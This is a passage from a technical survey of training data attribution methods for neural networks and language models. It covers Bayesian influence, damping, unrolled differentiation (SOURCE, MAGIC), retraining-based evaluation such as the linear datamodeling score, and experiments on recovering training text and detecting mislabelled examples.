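The localisation constant $\gamma$ controls how far the samples can stray. To draw them, the researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step is

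$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in B_t}\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t)+\gamma(\theta_t-\hat\theta)\right]+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t,$$

where $B_t$ is a random batch of $m$ examples, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. The constant $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. In practice, the user tunes the product $n\beta$, which acts as the effective number of training examples. At each step, the software records the losses on all the training and test examples of interest, and afterwards computes their covariances.

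The link with damping appears when the Laplace approximation replaces $p_\gamma$. For $\beta=1$, this is a Gaussian with covariance $(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$. Write $\delta=\theta-\hat\theta$ and expand both $\phi$ and $\ell_i$ to first order. Their covariance is then that of $g^{\top}\delta$ and $\nabla\ell_i^{\top}\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of $\phi$, so

$$-\mathrm{Cov}_\gamma(\phi,\ell_i)\approx-g^{\top}(H+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

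This is the damped influence function, with damping $\gamma$. The next term depends on the second derivatives of $\phi$ and $\ell_i$, and the exact covariance includes that term and all later terms. The sampler uses the real loss, so its estimate can reflect features that a second derivative doesn't capture, such as the steep rise on one side of a confident classifier's loss.

### Retraining tests and computing time

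Kreer and colleagues tested the method with the linear datamodeling score, a standard measure based on retraining. The tester trains the network again on many random subsets of the data, predicts the resulting test losses by adding up the influences of individual examples, and computes the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. (Kreer and colleagues' formula ranks the test examples within each retrained network. Most researchers instead rank the retrained networks for each test example, so the numbers are not directly comparable.)

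On a two-million-parameter image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Bayesian influence scored about the same as EK-FAC, and both beat the plain gradient product. Bayesian influence did slightly better when Kreer and colleagues attributed the losses to a small set of images and slightly worse for large sets. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network. The scores varied substantially between random seeds, and Kreer and colleagues concluded that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

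Bayesian influence did worse in the language-model test. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small open language model, 100 times on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia passages. EK-FAC scored 0.22, the gradient product 0.20, and Bayesian influence 0.11, which was its best result in a wide search over sampler settings. The researchers attribute the low score to the sampler rather than the covariance formula. They may be right, but they don't yet have a sampler that closes the gap.

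The case for Bayesian influence in large models therefore rests on speed. For the largest Pythia models tested, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. The test used 400 training sequences, 18 test prompts and 2,000 parameter samples. EK-FAC first had to fit its matrices on a million text samples, and for the 2.8-billion-parameter model it stored 41 gigabytes of intermediate results. Because there were so few influences to compute, this setup largely determined the difference in speed. The test did not measure accuracy, because retraining models this large would have taken too much compute.

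For a whole training set, the advantage would disappear. Each parameter sample requires a forward pass over every example scored, and a forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation of a training step. Scoring all the training data with 2,000 samples would therefore take about as much computation as 670 training passes, while large language models often train for only one pass. Bayesian influence suits narrower questions, such as which words in a few hundred documents affected which words in a response. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

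### The localisation constant as damping

The sampler still needs an arbitrary constant, $\gamma$. It draws from a distribution with $n\beta$ effective examples. Along a direction where the average loss has curvature $h$, this distribution has precision $n\beta h+\gamma = n\beta\,(h+\gamma/(n\beta))$. To leading order, $\gamma/(n\beta)$ therefore acts as damping on the Hessian of the average loss. The table shows this ratio for the settings that Kreer and colleagues used.

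| Experiment | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Equivalent damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Pythia-14M retraining | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet examples | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pythia-2.8B word pairs | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| Pythia speed test | 30 | 300 | 10 |

These values are large compared with published dampings for the average loss, which are often 0.001 or less. In the CIFAR-10 test, EK-FAC had a damping of only $10^{-8}$, yet the two methods scored about the same, which suggests the test was not very sensitive to flat directions.

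Strong localisation also removes much of the reason for sampling. With the CIFAR-10 settings and an average loss of $\theta^4$, the exponent is $200\theta^4+5{,}000\theta^2$. The second term keeps samples within about 0.01 of the trained value, where the first term is only 0.000002, so the samples carry almost no information about the quartic term. Detecting the quartic term would require a much smaller $\gamma$, but the sampler would then have to explore a larger region.

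Stopping early also adds to the effective damping, as it does with iterative solvers, because the variance in flat directions is still below its final value, $1/\gamma$. In the Pythia speed test, each chain ran for 500 steps with $\epsilon=0.000005$. With the plain sampler above, the variance in a flat direction would have reached only about half of $1/\gamma$ by then.

Kreer and colleagues say they have no rigorous way to choose $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which they regard as part of the definition of what they measure. On CIFAR-10, the scores stayed stable when they varied the equivalent damping from about 0.3 to 1,000, as long as they discarded the first 100 steps and the sampled losses had settled. On the language model, the scores depended strongly on the settings. Sampling avoids inverting the Hessian and some of the resulting numerical errors, but the user still has to decide how far the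 parameters may move in directions that the data barely constrain.

### Why a finite training run limits movement

A real training run already sets such a limit. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ for $T$ steps can move the parameters along a flat direction by at most $\eta T$ times the largest gradient in that direction. We can therefore ask how the trained network would have changed if the same $T$-step run had given one example less weight. Researchers estimate this change by differentiating the final parameters with respect to that example's weight through every training step, a method called unrolling.

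In the two-parameter model, the undamped influence function predicted a shift of 5 in the flat coordinate, but retraining to convergence gave a shift of 10. If training instead continues from the solution for 1,000 steps at a step size of 0.01, unrolling predicts a shift of 0.48, much closer to the 0.64 from actually training without the example.

Unrolling does not require convergence or a unique minimum, and it can account for when an example appeared during training. Memory limits its use, because the obvious way to compute the derivative stores the parameters at every step. By 2024, the largest network anyone had applied exact unrolling to had about 300,000 parameters.

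### Unrolling from a few checkpoints

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduced the memory with a method called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradient and Hessian as having constant averages within each one. For a segment of $K$ steps with average step size $\eta$, average Hessian $\bar H$ and average gradient $\bar g$ of the example, the effect of the example's weight by the end of the segment is $-r/n$, with

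$$r=\left(I-e^{-\eta K\bar H}\right)\bar H^{-1}\bar g.$$

The formula still contains an inverse, but the factor in front of it limits the product to $\eta K$, as stopping early does for an iterative solver. With a single segment, the formula therefore behaves much like an influence function with a damping of $1/(\eta K)$, which is set by the training schedule rather than by the user.

Each later segment multiplies the effect of earlier ones by $e^{-\eta Ks}$ along a direction of curvature $s$. With $\eta K=10$, only 0.005% of the effect remains at a curvature of 1, but 90% remains at a curvature of 0.01. The lasting influence of early data in this calculation is therefore mostly in flat directions, and truncation would miss it because it discards those directions.

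Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments and represented the curvature with EK-FAC. They tested several methods by training a clothing-image classifier on 100 random halves of the data, repeating each run with different seeds and averaging the results. The table gives linear datamodeling scores for influence estimates from one network and for estimates averaged over ten networks.

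| Method | One network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling with the Hessian set to zero | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Gradient products at several checkpoints | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The first row shows that unrolling works poorly without curvature. SOURCE also had the highest scores on most of the other tasks, including text classification and language modelling, but not on CIFAR-10 when the researchers averaged over ten networks.

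SOURCE's advantage was clearest when training was short or came in stages. Bae and colleagues trained some networks for only three passes through partly corrupted data, and others on one data set and then a second. SOURCE estimates from one network usually beat the other methods' estimates averaged over ten networks. When they trained linear models for longer, the gap between SOURCE and influence functions narrowed, which supports the explanation that finite training causes the gap.

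SOURCE takes about six times as long to compute as influence functions with EK-FAC, or about three times as long in a less accurate version that averages the parameters within each segment. The user also needs the saved checkpoints and the learning rates, which outside auditors rarely have. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and Hessians may change too drastically during the pretraining of large transformers to approximate them with constant averages within each segment. Using more segments would help but require more computation.

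### Exact derivatives of a training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative of the whole run without approximating it. Their method works backwards. For plain gradient descent on a summed loss, start with $v_T=g$, the gradient of the measurement at the final parameters. Then, for each step from the last to the first, compute

$$v_t=(I-\eta H_t)\,v_{t+1},$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of that step's batch. Whenever example $i$ is in the batch, add $-\eta\,v_{t+1}^{\top}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$ to its influence. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one measurement. The Hessian only multiplies vectors, so small eigenvalues cause no trouble, and the same approach works for optimisers such as Adam.

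To save memory, MAGIC stores only some intermediate states. It reconstructs the others when needed by repeating the training steps from the last saved checkpoint, as explained in *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to imitation learning. The number of states in memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. One measurement takes three to five times as much computation as training the network.

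Ilyas and Engstrom also changed what they predict. When two runs on the same data give different networks because of random initialisation and data order, no method can predict that difference from the data, so they fix all the randomness and ask how this particular network would have changed with different training data. When they removed random sets of 1% of the training images from CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, because the estimate is still a linear extrapolation.

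These scores come from different tests, so they don't show that MAGIC is twice as accurate as SOURCE. Bae and colleagues removed half the data and predicted averages over random seeds, while Ilyas and Engstrom removed much less data and reproduced every random choice.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds. MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages from stories, MAGIC scored above 0.99 at both removal rates.

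Each test example needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the network, so 500 test examples would take as much as training 1,500 to 2,500 networks. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this by starting the backward pass from a weighted sum of test gradients. Because the pass is linear, it produces the same weighted sum of influences, and a few such sums can approximate the individual influences. For 500 test examples, their best method scored only 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the language model with 50 backward passes, and 0.45 and 0.55 with 100.

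MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights only slightly changes the derivative. Otherwise the exact derivative is useless for prediction, because it applies only to an extremely small change in the weights. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures are not smooth, and that finding a smooth version can take work. Their simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

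### From short windows to a full pretraining run

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts, verbal procedures and code traces. The models had to solve 200 problems that required an addition followed by a multiplication, an order the researchers had kept out of the training data.

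The calculation failed for a full run of 30,518 steps with 86 million parameters. The vector in the backward pass grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the influence scores overflowed. A number that starts at 1 and grows at that rate exceeds the range of 32-bit arithmetic after about 20,000 steps. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues had shown that negative curvature can cause such growth. MAGIC avoids dividing by small eigenvalues, but negative ones can still make it fail.

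Lee and colleagues then limited the length of the vector during the backward pass. This made every score finite but didn't make them accurate. The linear datamodeling scores were 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, which is consistent with chance because each test used only 12 retrained models. The growth may explain the inaccuracy, since it takes the retrained network too far from the original for a linear estimate. Increasing the damping inside the optimiser to make training smoother stopped the model from learning the task.

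Short windows worked much better. The researchers took four checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, trained each for 100 more steps on new text, and attributed only those steps. The median scores were at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. A simple gradient product at one checkpoint scored near zero in the same kind of test. In the 86-million-parameter model, extending a window to 400 steps reduced the score to −0.08, although the researchers also changed the batch size. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise identifies the learning rate and the length of the run as the two main influences on one kind of error in related methods.

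These results are compatible with those of Ilyas and Engstrom, whose language-model tests covered only fine-tuning. There is good evidence for exact unrolling in fine-tuning, but the evidence so far is against it for pretraining from scratch.

Even the accurate scores were specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in a run with another seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.09. The formats of the most influential blocks varied less between runs. Worked examples and isolated facts were over-represented by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6 among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks, and other runs showed similar patterns.

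In a separate test, the researchers removed one format at a time and trained for eight passes through the remaining data. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they removed random blocks instead. Without isolated facts, it solved 126. Ranking the four formats by their effect on the test loss gave the same order as ranking them by over-representation. With only four formats, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24.

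### Training as a random draw

If the ranking of individual examples changes with the random seed, it is unclear what we can learn about the data from an influence estimate for one run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating training as a draw from a probability distribution over networks. Attribution should then predict how removing an example changes that distribution. The removal may change a prediction's average, its variance or the whole shape of its distribution.

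The choice can affect which example looks most important. In a small regression problem, removing one data point moved the average prediction at a test input more than removing any other. Removing a different point moved the average only modestly but made the prediction vary much more between training runs. An auditor who measured only average influence would miss the second point, even though the reliability of the prediction depended on it.

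Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate such changes by training several networks, using unrolling to shift each one as if the example were missing, and comparing the two sets. On a regression task about concrete, the shifted networks were closer than the originals to networks retrained without the example. Bayesian influence fits into the same framework because it estimates how an average over a distribution of parameters changes.

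The distributional view also gives a new justification for using the inverse Hessian. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function as training continues. The limit uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves out the zero ones. It may also include a component in the directions of zero curvature that depends on the history of the run. The proof doesn't require a convex loss or a single minimum. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 0.9 late in training, and the gradients of the predictions had tiny components in the directions of zero curvature.

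However, the conditions exclude the difficult cases. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, which removes the restriction that finite training puts on movement in flat directions. The non-zero eigenvalues must also stay above some fixed positive value. A long tail of tiny eigenvalues can still satisfy this condition, but training may then take far longer than any real run to approach the limit.

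Whether to fix the randomness or average over it depends on the question. Someone investigating why a deployed network gave a particular answer needs the influence on that network. A developer deciding whether to drop a data source before the next training run needs the average effect, or the effect on the variance. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-network estimates over many seeds also answers the developer's question, though each seed requires its own training run and backward passes.

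Randomness in training also makes the estimates harder to check. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions do poorly in leave-one-out tests partly because of noise. Removing one example from a large data set barely changes the distribution of trained networks, while a new seed can change an individual network a lot. Detecting the effect of the removal therefore takes many training runs with the example and many without it, and a mismatch with a single retrained network is weak evidence that the estimate was wrong.

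## Do influence estimates predict what retraining does?

The three views of the inverse Hessian lead to different expectations about retraining. If small eigenvalues contribute mostly noise, damping them should do little harm. If flat directions contain information about the training data, discarding them should make influence estimates worse. If the quadratic approximation is the problem, a more accurate inverse shouldn't help much. Researchers have tested these expectations by retraining networks, but their tests don't all measure the same thing.

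### Measures of agreement

The oldest test is leave-one-out retraining. The tester picks a test example, removes one training example, retrains the model and records the change in the loss on the test example. The tester repeats this for a few dozen training examples, one at a time, then correlates the recorded changes with the influence estimates, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the two lists. With 40 removals, the rank correlation between unrelated lists has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a single result of 0.3 may be due to chance.

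Because a new random seed can change a network more than removing one example does, many researchers prefer the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which tests predictions about large groups. Let $\tau_i$ be the estimated effect of including example $i$ on some measurement, such as a test loss. Let $S_1,\dots,S_M$ be random subsets of the training data, typically 100 subsets with half the examples each. The score for one test example is

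$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\left(\big[\bar\phi(S_j)\big]_{j=1}^{M},\;\Big[\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big]_{j=1}^{M}\right),$$

where $\bar\phi(S_j)$ is the measurement averaged over networks trained on $S_j$ with different seeds, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation. The tester then averages the scores of many test examples.

A high LDS is evidence that a method orders the examples well, but not that its estimates have the right size or even the right sign. Suppose the true effects $t_i$ of the examples are additive. Over random subsets of a fixed size, the covariance between $\sum\tau_i$ and $\sum t_i$ is then proportional to the covariance between $\tau_i$ and $t_i$ across the training set. With an ordinary correlation in place of Spearman's, the score would therefore equal the correlation between the estimated and true effects of individual examples. Doubling every estimate doesn't change the score,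 and neither does adding the same constant to every estimate, because that shifts the prediction for every subset equally.

Other tests check only the highest-ranked training examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes one for the language model GPT-2. The tester ranks training passages by their total influence on 50 validation passages, removes the highest-ranked ones, fine-tunes the model again and compares the result with that of removing random passages. In a recovery test, the tester already knows which examples matter, or has deliberately mislabeled some, and checks whether the method ranks those examples highly.

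### The dispute over fragility

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining on datasets ranging from Iris, which contains measurements of 150 flowers, to the photographs in ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for small convolutional networks, often wrong for deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50, and very imprecise on ImageNet. Weight decay, depth, width, the choice of test example and the randomness of the solver all strongly affected their accuracy.

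Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They varied the depth with five units in every hidden layer, and the width with a single hidden layer. They trained with and without a weight decay of 0.005, and computed influence with a damping of 0.01. After training for 60,000 passes, they removed each of the 40 highest-loss examples in turn, and trained the final layer for another 7,500 passes each time.

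Neither depth nor width had a statistically significant effect on the correlation. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with network size, as Basu and colleagues had found, but this didn't make the estimates worse. Epifano and colleagues attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

They retrained only the final layer and computed influence only for its parameters. With the other layers fixed, training the final layer is a logistic regression, whose loss is convex however deep the network is. In the depth experiment, that layer always had five inputs and three outputs. The experiment is good evidence against a trend in this setup, but it hardly tests whether influence functions work for deep, non-convex networks.

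On larger data, the two groups agree. Epifano and colleagues tested three networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, using weight decay of 0.001 and ten repetitions. Only the smallest network, on digits, showed a significant correlation between the estimates and the true changes, and the correlation fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. But they dispute the conclusion that influence functions are at fault. During retraining on the digits, the test loss jumped around, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. They also show two cases with the same rank correlation of about 0.85, though the estimates matched the true changes apart from scale in only one of them.

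These objections make a low correlation harder to interpret, but they don't make the estimates accurate. Bae and colleagues explain more specifically that damped estimates predict the proximal Bregman response function instead of the result of retraining. The two differ mainly in their starting point, their damping and how they treat unfinished training.

### Testing more exact curvature

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The networks were small enough that the exact Hessian could be computed. The researchers computed the LDS from 5,000 retrained networks per setting, and replaced the Hessian with successively cruder approximations. More exact curvature generally gave better scores. The Hessian scored best or tied with the GGN, followed by the GGN without interactions between layers,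 then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

The table shows how much of the total loss in LDS came from each step, for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

| Simplification | 10 passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Early in training, most of the loss came from replacing the Hessian with the GGN. The GGN omits the curvature contributed by the network's errors, which are still large after ten passes. After 1,000 passes, the choice between the two hardly mattered. All the methods also differed less by then, so the last column shows shares of a smaller total.

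Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues account for most of the numerical error and most of the loss in attribution quality. Their figures support only the first claim. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused more than half of the numerical error in most settings, but at most 46% of the loss in LDS. A small numerical error can lower LDS more than a large one if it affects directions that the predictions depend on.

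The researchers used no damping, because it would have hidden the differences between the matrices. Instead, they ignored all directions in which the average loss had a curvature below 0.0001 in absolute value, or about 0.16 for the summed loss. They didn't vary this cutoff, so we can't tell from this experiment whether including flatter directions would improve or worsen the estimates.

Andrew Wang and colleagues tested larger networks in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up the iterative solver LiSSA. With $P$ for the EK-FAC matrix and $\tilde\lambda$ for its damping, each step is

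$$v_{t+1}=v_t+\eta\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\left[g-(G+\lambda I)v_t\right].$$

ASTRA rescales each direction by its approximate curvature, so steep directions no longer force small steps in flat ones. In the two-parameter model with curvatures 100 and 0.01, suppose EK-FAC estimates the steep curvature correctly but overestimates the flat one as 0.02. With $\eta=1$ and no damping, each step halves the remaining error in the flat direction, so the error falls below 5% after five steps, compared with about 30,000 for LiSSA. If EK-FAC were exact, one step would be enough.

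Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on small regression problems, image classifiers and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For GPT-2 alone, measuring the true effects required fine-tuning 1,000 models. Both methods used the same damping in each setting, derived from the length of training and the learning rate, so differences in damping can't explain the results. ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps and was more accurate than EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many of them, and often 0.6 when estimates from several networks were averaged. The largest gain was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where averaged estimates scored 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, and ASTRA can correct the resulting errors.

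They also directly tested whether the flat directions matter, using classifiers of digits and clothing with a damping of only 0.0001. They projected the solution onto the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a cutoff, which they lowered in tenfold steps from 0.1 to 0.00001. Keeping only the steep directions lowered the LDS considerably. The LDS also kept rising after the solver had converged in the steep directions, because the flatter ones were still improving.

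This result supports the claim that flat directions contain information about the data, at least for these two small classifiers and the test examples the researchers picked. It therefore counts against the argument for truncation, that small eigenvalues contribute mostly noise. Damping can hide the effect. Wang and colleagues note that ASTRA's advantage over plain LiSSA was larger with this small damping, since a larger $\lambda$ makes both methods treat the flat directions alike.

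More exact curvature therefore improves the estimates, contrary to the strongest form of the third view, but a correlation of 0.6 still accounts for only 36% of the variation in the ranks. MAGIC, which differentiates through the training run, reached a correlation above 0.9, but in an easier test that fixed all randomness and removed little data.

### Why influence functions underestimate removal

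Even with an exact Hessian and a convex loss, the influence function gives too small an answer, because removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature. A Newton step accounts for this by using the Hessian of the remaining data. For a model that is linear in its parameters, with half the squared error as its loss, the Newton step is exact. It gives

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta=\frac{(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=g_i^{\top}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i,$$

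where $g_i$ is the gradient of the prediction at $x_i$. The numerator is the usual influence estimate. Statisticians call $h_i$ the leverage of the example, and it is also the Laplace variance of the prediction at $x_i$ when the noise has variance 1. The more uncertain the model is at a training input, the more the influence function underestimates the effect of removing that example.

In the two-parameter model without damping, every training input has a leverage of 0.5, so the true shift is twice the estimate. This is why retraining moved the flat coordinate by 10 when the influence function predicted 5. The leverages add up to MacKay's effective number of parameters, $\gamma$, so their average over $n$ training examples is $\gamma/n$. For an example of average leverage, the estimate is 1% too small if $\gamma/n$ is 1%, and the true effect is ten times the estimate if $\gamma/n$ is 90%.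 Examples with high leverage rank too low because their effects are underestimated the most.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) derives how these errors grow in logistic regression with normally distributed features and no damping. The analysis covers removing $k$ of $n$ examples, each with $d$ features, where $k$ and $d$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the average errors for random removals are as follows.

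| Quantity | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Distance from Newton step to retraining | $kd/n^2$ |
| Distance from influence estimate to Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

The second distance divided by the first is $\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k}$. With 100 times as many features as removed examples, the influence estimate is therefore roughly ten times less accurate than the Newton step. Earlier proofs assumed that the loss has at least a minimum upward curvature everywhere. Logistic regression without regularisation violates this assumption, and with a small penalty the bounds are useless because they grow as $1/\lambda^3$. Rubinstein and Hopkins need the minimum curvature only near the point where the Newton step ends.

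The Newton step requires a new inverse for every group of removed examples, so few people use it at scale. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest a correction that takes less computation. They add up the Newton estimates for single removals and multiply the sum by $n/(n-k)$, because removing $k$ of $n$ examples at random shrinks the Hessian by a fraction of about $k/n$. On movie reviews, with a classifier trained on fixed features from a language model, the corrected estimates were much more accurate than influence functions.

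When half the data is removed, $n/(n-k)$ is 2, so an influence estimate can be too small by a factor of two even when every leverage is tiny. This error doesn't affect the LDS because the factor is the same for every subset. The theory covers only convex problems with many more examples than parameters, so it can't fully explain the error in a large network.

### Recovering removed text from language models

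Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions can find the text from which a language model learned something. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with 125 million parameters for the smaller amounts of text and 356 million for the larger. For each grammatical rule they studied, they trained a second model without the sentences that exemplify it. If only the first model preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect variant, they took this as a sign that it had learned the preference from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

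The four rules concern quantifiers ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars"), words such as "anymore" that need a negation, word order in questions, and reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"). To isolate each rule, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect variant from its influence on the correct one. They ranked samples of five million training sentences by this difference.

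They compared three methods against a baseline, BM25, a standard text-search formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. GradSim compares gradients without any curvature. TrackStar rescales compressed gradients with an empirical Fisher matrix fitted to both the training and test sentences. K-FAC was run with damping of a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. The table shows results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Its last three columns give the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that came from the removed material.

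| Rule | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, material removed | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Words needing negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC did best on all four rules, so curvature helped here too. But TrackStar's correction gave much worse results on question word order than no correction. Text search matched K-FAC on question word order, did worse on quantifiers and words needing negation, and scored perfectly on reflexive pronouns. The perfect score is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers had removed every sentence containing a reflexive pronoun, and a search for "himself" will return almost only those sentences.

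The influence methods also relied heavily on individual words. Depending on the rule, 79% to 99% of K-FAC's correct results contained the same key word or construction as the test sentence. Many of its other results were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but may help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

The methods did less well on facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names in the fact, and only 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar was the best method, slightly ahead of K-FAC, and text search was worse than both. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top results mentioned only one of the two names, and some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a name more weight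 when the text is very short.

Part of this weakness may come from the test itself. In the Wikipedia experiment, 261 facts went from right to wrong when the researchers removed the supporting sentences, but 158 went from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the improvements to the removal of competing answers. Such indirect effects may also account for many of the 261 changes in the other direction, in which case the model's knowledge of those facts did not come from the removed sentences about them. The corresponding counts were 354 and 103 for reflexive pronouns, and 69 and 1 for quantifiers, where recovery was best. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not separate these effects from random variation.

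The details of the curvature approximation mattered less than in the LDS tests. Changing the damping from 0.1 to 0.01 times the mean eigenvalue changed average recovery by less than two percentage points, and EK-FAC was at most half a point better than K-FAC when compared like for like. In a small check with 16 sentence pairs per rule, another way of applying EK-FAC produced rankings that correlated only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others, yet its recovery was at most six points below the best. Different rankings can evidently find equally relevant sentences, so good recovery doesn't show that one sentence should rank above another.

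Recovery also doesn't show that removing the highest-ranked sentences would change the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* provides some evidence that it would. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, for 15 grammatical rules, removing the most influential sentences that didn't directly exemplify the rule lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a text-search method, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. An auditor looking for documents that state a fact may do as well with a search engine. The reason to compute influence is to find documents that affected the model without sharing its words, and Sindlinger and colleagues found some of these. For quantifiers, question word order and facts, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone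 gave similar results to ranking by the difference. For reflexive pronouns and words needing negation, ranking by the correct sentence alone recovered much less.

### Detecting mislabelled examples

Finding wrong labels is the most popular test of influence functions, partly because it needs no retraining. As in the tests of truncation, the tester changes some labels at random and ranks the training examples by self-influence, their influence on their own loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect examples with wrong labels to rank high, which is that the rest of the data gives those labels little support, so the network has to change to fit them.

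For a network with one output, the size of the self-influence has a simple form. The loss gradient is $r_ig_i$, where $r_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. With the GGN and damping,

$$\nabla\ell_i^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i=r_i^2\,g_i^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i.$$

An example's self-influence is the squared slope of its loss with respect to the network's output, multiplied by the linearised Laplace variance at that input. Only the variance depends on the curvature, so a method that inverts the Hessian poorly can still find wrong labels if the network fits them badly. Self-influence should therefore be compared with training loss, as Koh and Liang did on a collection of emails. Checking the messages with the highest self-influence repaired the labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss. Bae and colleagues compared influence functions only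 with random checking. They found that a damping of 0.001 was good enough to locate wrong labels on handwritten digits, even though such estimates need not match leave-one-out retraining.

Closer agreement with the exact influence formula doesn't guarantee better detection of wrong labels. *DataInf* (2023) tested an approximation that takes little compute on fine-tuned language models, with 20 runs on each of four data sets. The approximation detected wrong labels at least as well as the exact influence function, and clearly better than LiSSA or the plain gradient product.

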